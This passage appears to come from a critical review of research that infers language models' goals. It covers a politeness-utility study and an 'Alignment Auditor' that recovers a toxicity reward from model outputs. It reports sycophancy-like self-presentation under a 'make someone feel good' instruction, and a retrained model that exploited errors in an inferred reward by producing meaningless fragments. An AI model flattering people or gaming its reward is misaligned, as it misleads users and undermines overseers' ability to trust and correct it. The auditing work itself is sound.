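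Murthy and colleagues used a uniform prior and ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Stan, a program for Bayesian inference, with four chains of 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 samples each. To find out what each phrase meant to a language model, they asked it separately whether the phrase described each rating. They averaged its answers and used the averages in the speaker model as if they were exact.

The intervals may be too narrow for another reason. For each rating, the researchers averaged the model's answers over 13 stories and ten pairs of names, then converted the averages into 104 choices. If changing the names didn't affect the answers, each rating would have only 13 independent choices as evidence, and the intervals should be about 2.8 times as wide.

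They tested models from three companies. The last column below uses β to calculate how much higher one phrase's total utility must be to make it three times as likely as another.

| Company | Estimated β | 95% interval | Advantage for 3-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.52 | 3.13–3.89 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI | 4.78 | 3.93–5.65 | 0.23 |
| Google | 6.19 | 5.50–6.88 | 0.18 |

Murthy and colleagues take values above 1 as evidence that the utilities influence the choice of phrase, but any value above zero would mean that, whatever the units.

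The models were versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the estimates do not describe current systems.

### Do the inferred weights respond to instructions?

The most useful test of these weights deliberately changed the models' goals. Instructions to be informative raised w_inf and φ. Instructions to be both informative and kind gave a more balanced φ. The shifts were similar across the three companies' models and larger than those in people given comparable instructions, so the method detects a known change in goals.

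The instruction to make someone feel good lowered w_inf and φ, as expected, but mainly raised the weight on self-presentation instead of the weight on kindness. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, with the model trying to look kind without valuing kindness. Alternatively, the two objectives may be hard to separate. When φ is low, both favour flattering phrases, so the choices may determine their combined influence better than the weight on each. A plot of the joint posterior would help to distinguish these explanations. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would provide stronger evidence.

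Models that reasoned before answering had a higher φ than models that did not, by about 0.23 with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 with a medium one. The difference between the two budgets was not significant. Reasoning was also associated with a higher w_inf in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but Google's showed no significant difference in any weight. Each company's reasoning and non-reasoning models were different models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from their other differences.

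The researchers also trained a second set of models themselves, which gave them more control. They combined two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two sets of preference data and two training algorithms, and inferred the weights at regular points during training. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training. Qwen's weight on informing (w_inf) stayed higher than Llama's throughout, whichever data and algorithm the researchers used. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher w_inf, while training on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher w_soc.

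These results suggest that the starting model matters more than the preference data, at least after one pass through the data. The choice of algorithm made little difference, but this comparison was weak because one of the algorithms used a reward model trained partly on the same two datasets.

Murthy and colleagues also checked predictions on held-out answers from the commercial models. The mean squared error was 0.03 with the inferred parameters and 0.06 with parameters drawn at random from a prior, which is an easy baseline to beat. If the error is an average over the eight phrases, 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of 17 percentage points in a phrase's probability, so the model could be improved. A stronger test would compare the full model with one that had only two of the objectives. The held-out answers also covered the same ratings and instructions as the rest, so this check did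 not show whether the weights predict choices with new tradeoffs.

The study supports statements such as "under this model of politeness, this training data increased the weight on informing". It does not show that the same weights apply in open-ended conversation. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that such models are specific to one domain and that the three human goals may not best describe a language model.

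### The Alignment Auditor: recovering a training objective

Bou and colleagues trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the text alone. For each prompt, they collected one completion from the model before training and one from the model after training, and treated the trained model's completion as preferred.

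The vector x(o) represents a completion o and is the average of the language model's internal activations. The completion's reward is assumed to be θ·x(o). The weights θ have a Gaussian prior and can be negative. The likelihood is Bradley–Terry with a fixed β.

Nobody actually compared the two completions, but the formula has a justification that the paper does not give. The training maximised the reward minus κ times the model's divergence from its original version. The best policy for this goal multiplies each completion's original probability by exp(R/κ), where R is the reward, and rescales the results. Now take one completion from each model, in unknown order. Bayes' rule gives the probability that o₁ came from the trained model as

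1 / (1 + exp(−(R(o₁) − R(o₂))/κ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1/κ. It holds if training reached its optimum, and it captures whatever training changed, including side effects the classifier never rewarded.

The inferred reward identified the trained model's completion in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. When scoring single texts, it ranked a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one with probability 0.83 for the 1B model and 0.92 for the 8B model.

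Toxicity in the everyday sense cannot explain all of the accuracy on pairs. Before training, between 12% and 26% of the models' completions were toxic on a set of high-risk prompts. If toxic completions were about as common in the pairs, a perfect detector that only separated toxic from non-toxic text would choose correctly in pairs with a toxic completion and guess in the rest, for an accuracy of at most about 63%. The remaining accuracy could come from smaller differences in toxicity or from unrelated changes in style.

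Bou and colleagues repeated the procedure with a helpfulness reward and got an accuracy of about 73% with both Llama models.

### Why the Auditor's posterior had to narrow

The Auditor processes the data in five rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next. Bou and colleagues measure uncertainty by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs stayed almost the same. They conclude that sequential updating removes much of the ambiguity about the reward.

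The change looks much smaller per weight. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have 2,048 entries, so if each has one weight, the typical standard deviation fell from about 0.95 to 0.80. The same conversion gives 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has twice as many entries. Its individual weights are therefore less certain, even though its total of −1,285 is lower than Llama-3.2-1B's −897.

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in five parts or all at once, so splitting the data into rounds cannot by itself reduce ambiguity. Any narrowing must come from additional data, or from the approximation and the procedure used to fit it.

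Nor does narrowing show that the inferred reward is correct. In the Auditor's model, each pair adds

β² × P(1 − P) × (difference in feature i)²

to the precision of weight i, where precision is one divided by the variance and P is the predicted probability of the preferred completion, with P(1 − P) averaged over the approximate posterior. This amount is never negative, so a properly fitted posterior narrows in every round whatever the labels are. It would narrow even if a coin toss decided which completion was preferred. In fact, random labels would usually narrow it faster, because P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. Bou and colleagues suggest that a widening posterior would reveal conflicting data, but in this model it would reveal only a problem with the computation.

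The approximation can also hide ambiguity, because it gives each weight its own variance and ignores correlations between weights. Suppose two features always have the same value, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If both prior standard deviations are 1 and the data raise each precision to 101, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.10 for each weight. The correct figure is 0.71, because one weight can rise while the other falls without changing the sum. Entries of a text embedding are often strongly correlated, so this is likely to matter here.

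### What the diagnostics and retraining add

The Auditor's uncertainty helps to detect unusual inputs. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected completions. Using the variance of the inferred reward, they scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier's output scored 0.55 to 0.58.

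They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a completion's distance from the training data. This correlation is largely built into the method. The variance is a sum of squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight, and the features are scaled to average zero in the training data. Any text with extreme features therefore has a high variance. The variance is useful for flagging texts on which the inferred reward is unreliable, but it cannot show that the reward is right for ordinary texts.

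The strongest evidence comes from retraining. Bou and colleagues trained the original model with the posterior mean as its reward and compared the results with training on the real classifier. With the first-round posterior, the model exploited errors in the reward, avoiding toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" that had no connection to the prompt. With the posteriors from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier.

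This shows that the later rewards were good enough to train a small model for this purpose. It also shows that accuracy on pairs is a limited check, since the single-round and five-round rewards differed by less than one percentage point on that measure. Retraining exposes errors that do not appear on fixed examples, because the model searches for text with a high inferred reward. The researchers could judge the outcome only because they had chosen the true objective. An auditor who did not know what a model had been trained for could not make the same comparison.

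Each of the Auditor's weights applies to one entry of an embedding. The entries have no agreed meaning or unit, so the ratio of two weights can't be interpreted as a tradeoff between nameable objectives. Rotating the embedding and the weights together would also change every individual weight without changing the reward of any text. The experiments recovered toxicity and helpfulness separately and never estimated the tradeoff between them. Bou and colleagues list inference over several objectives as future work.

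An auditor who wanted that exchange rate could replace the embedding with a few named scores, such as toxicity and helpfulness, much as Shen and colleagues do with their quality measures. The auditor could then use the embedding to check whether the scores leave something out, because it is more likely to reflect a change in the model that none of them measures.
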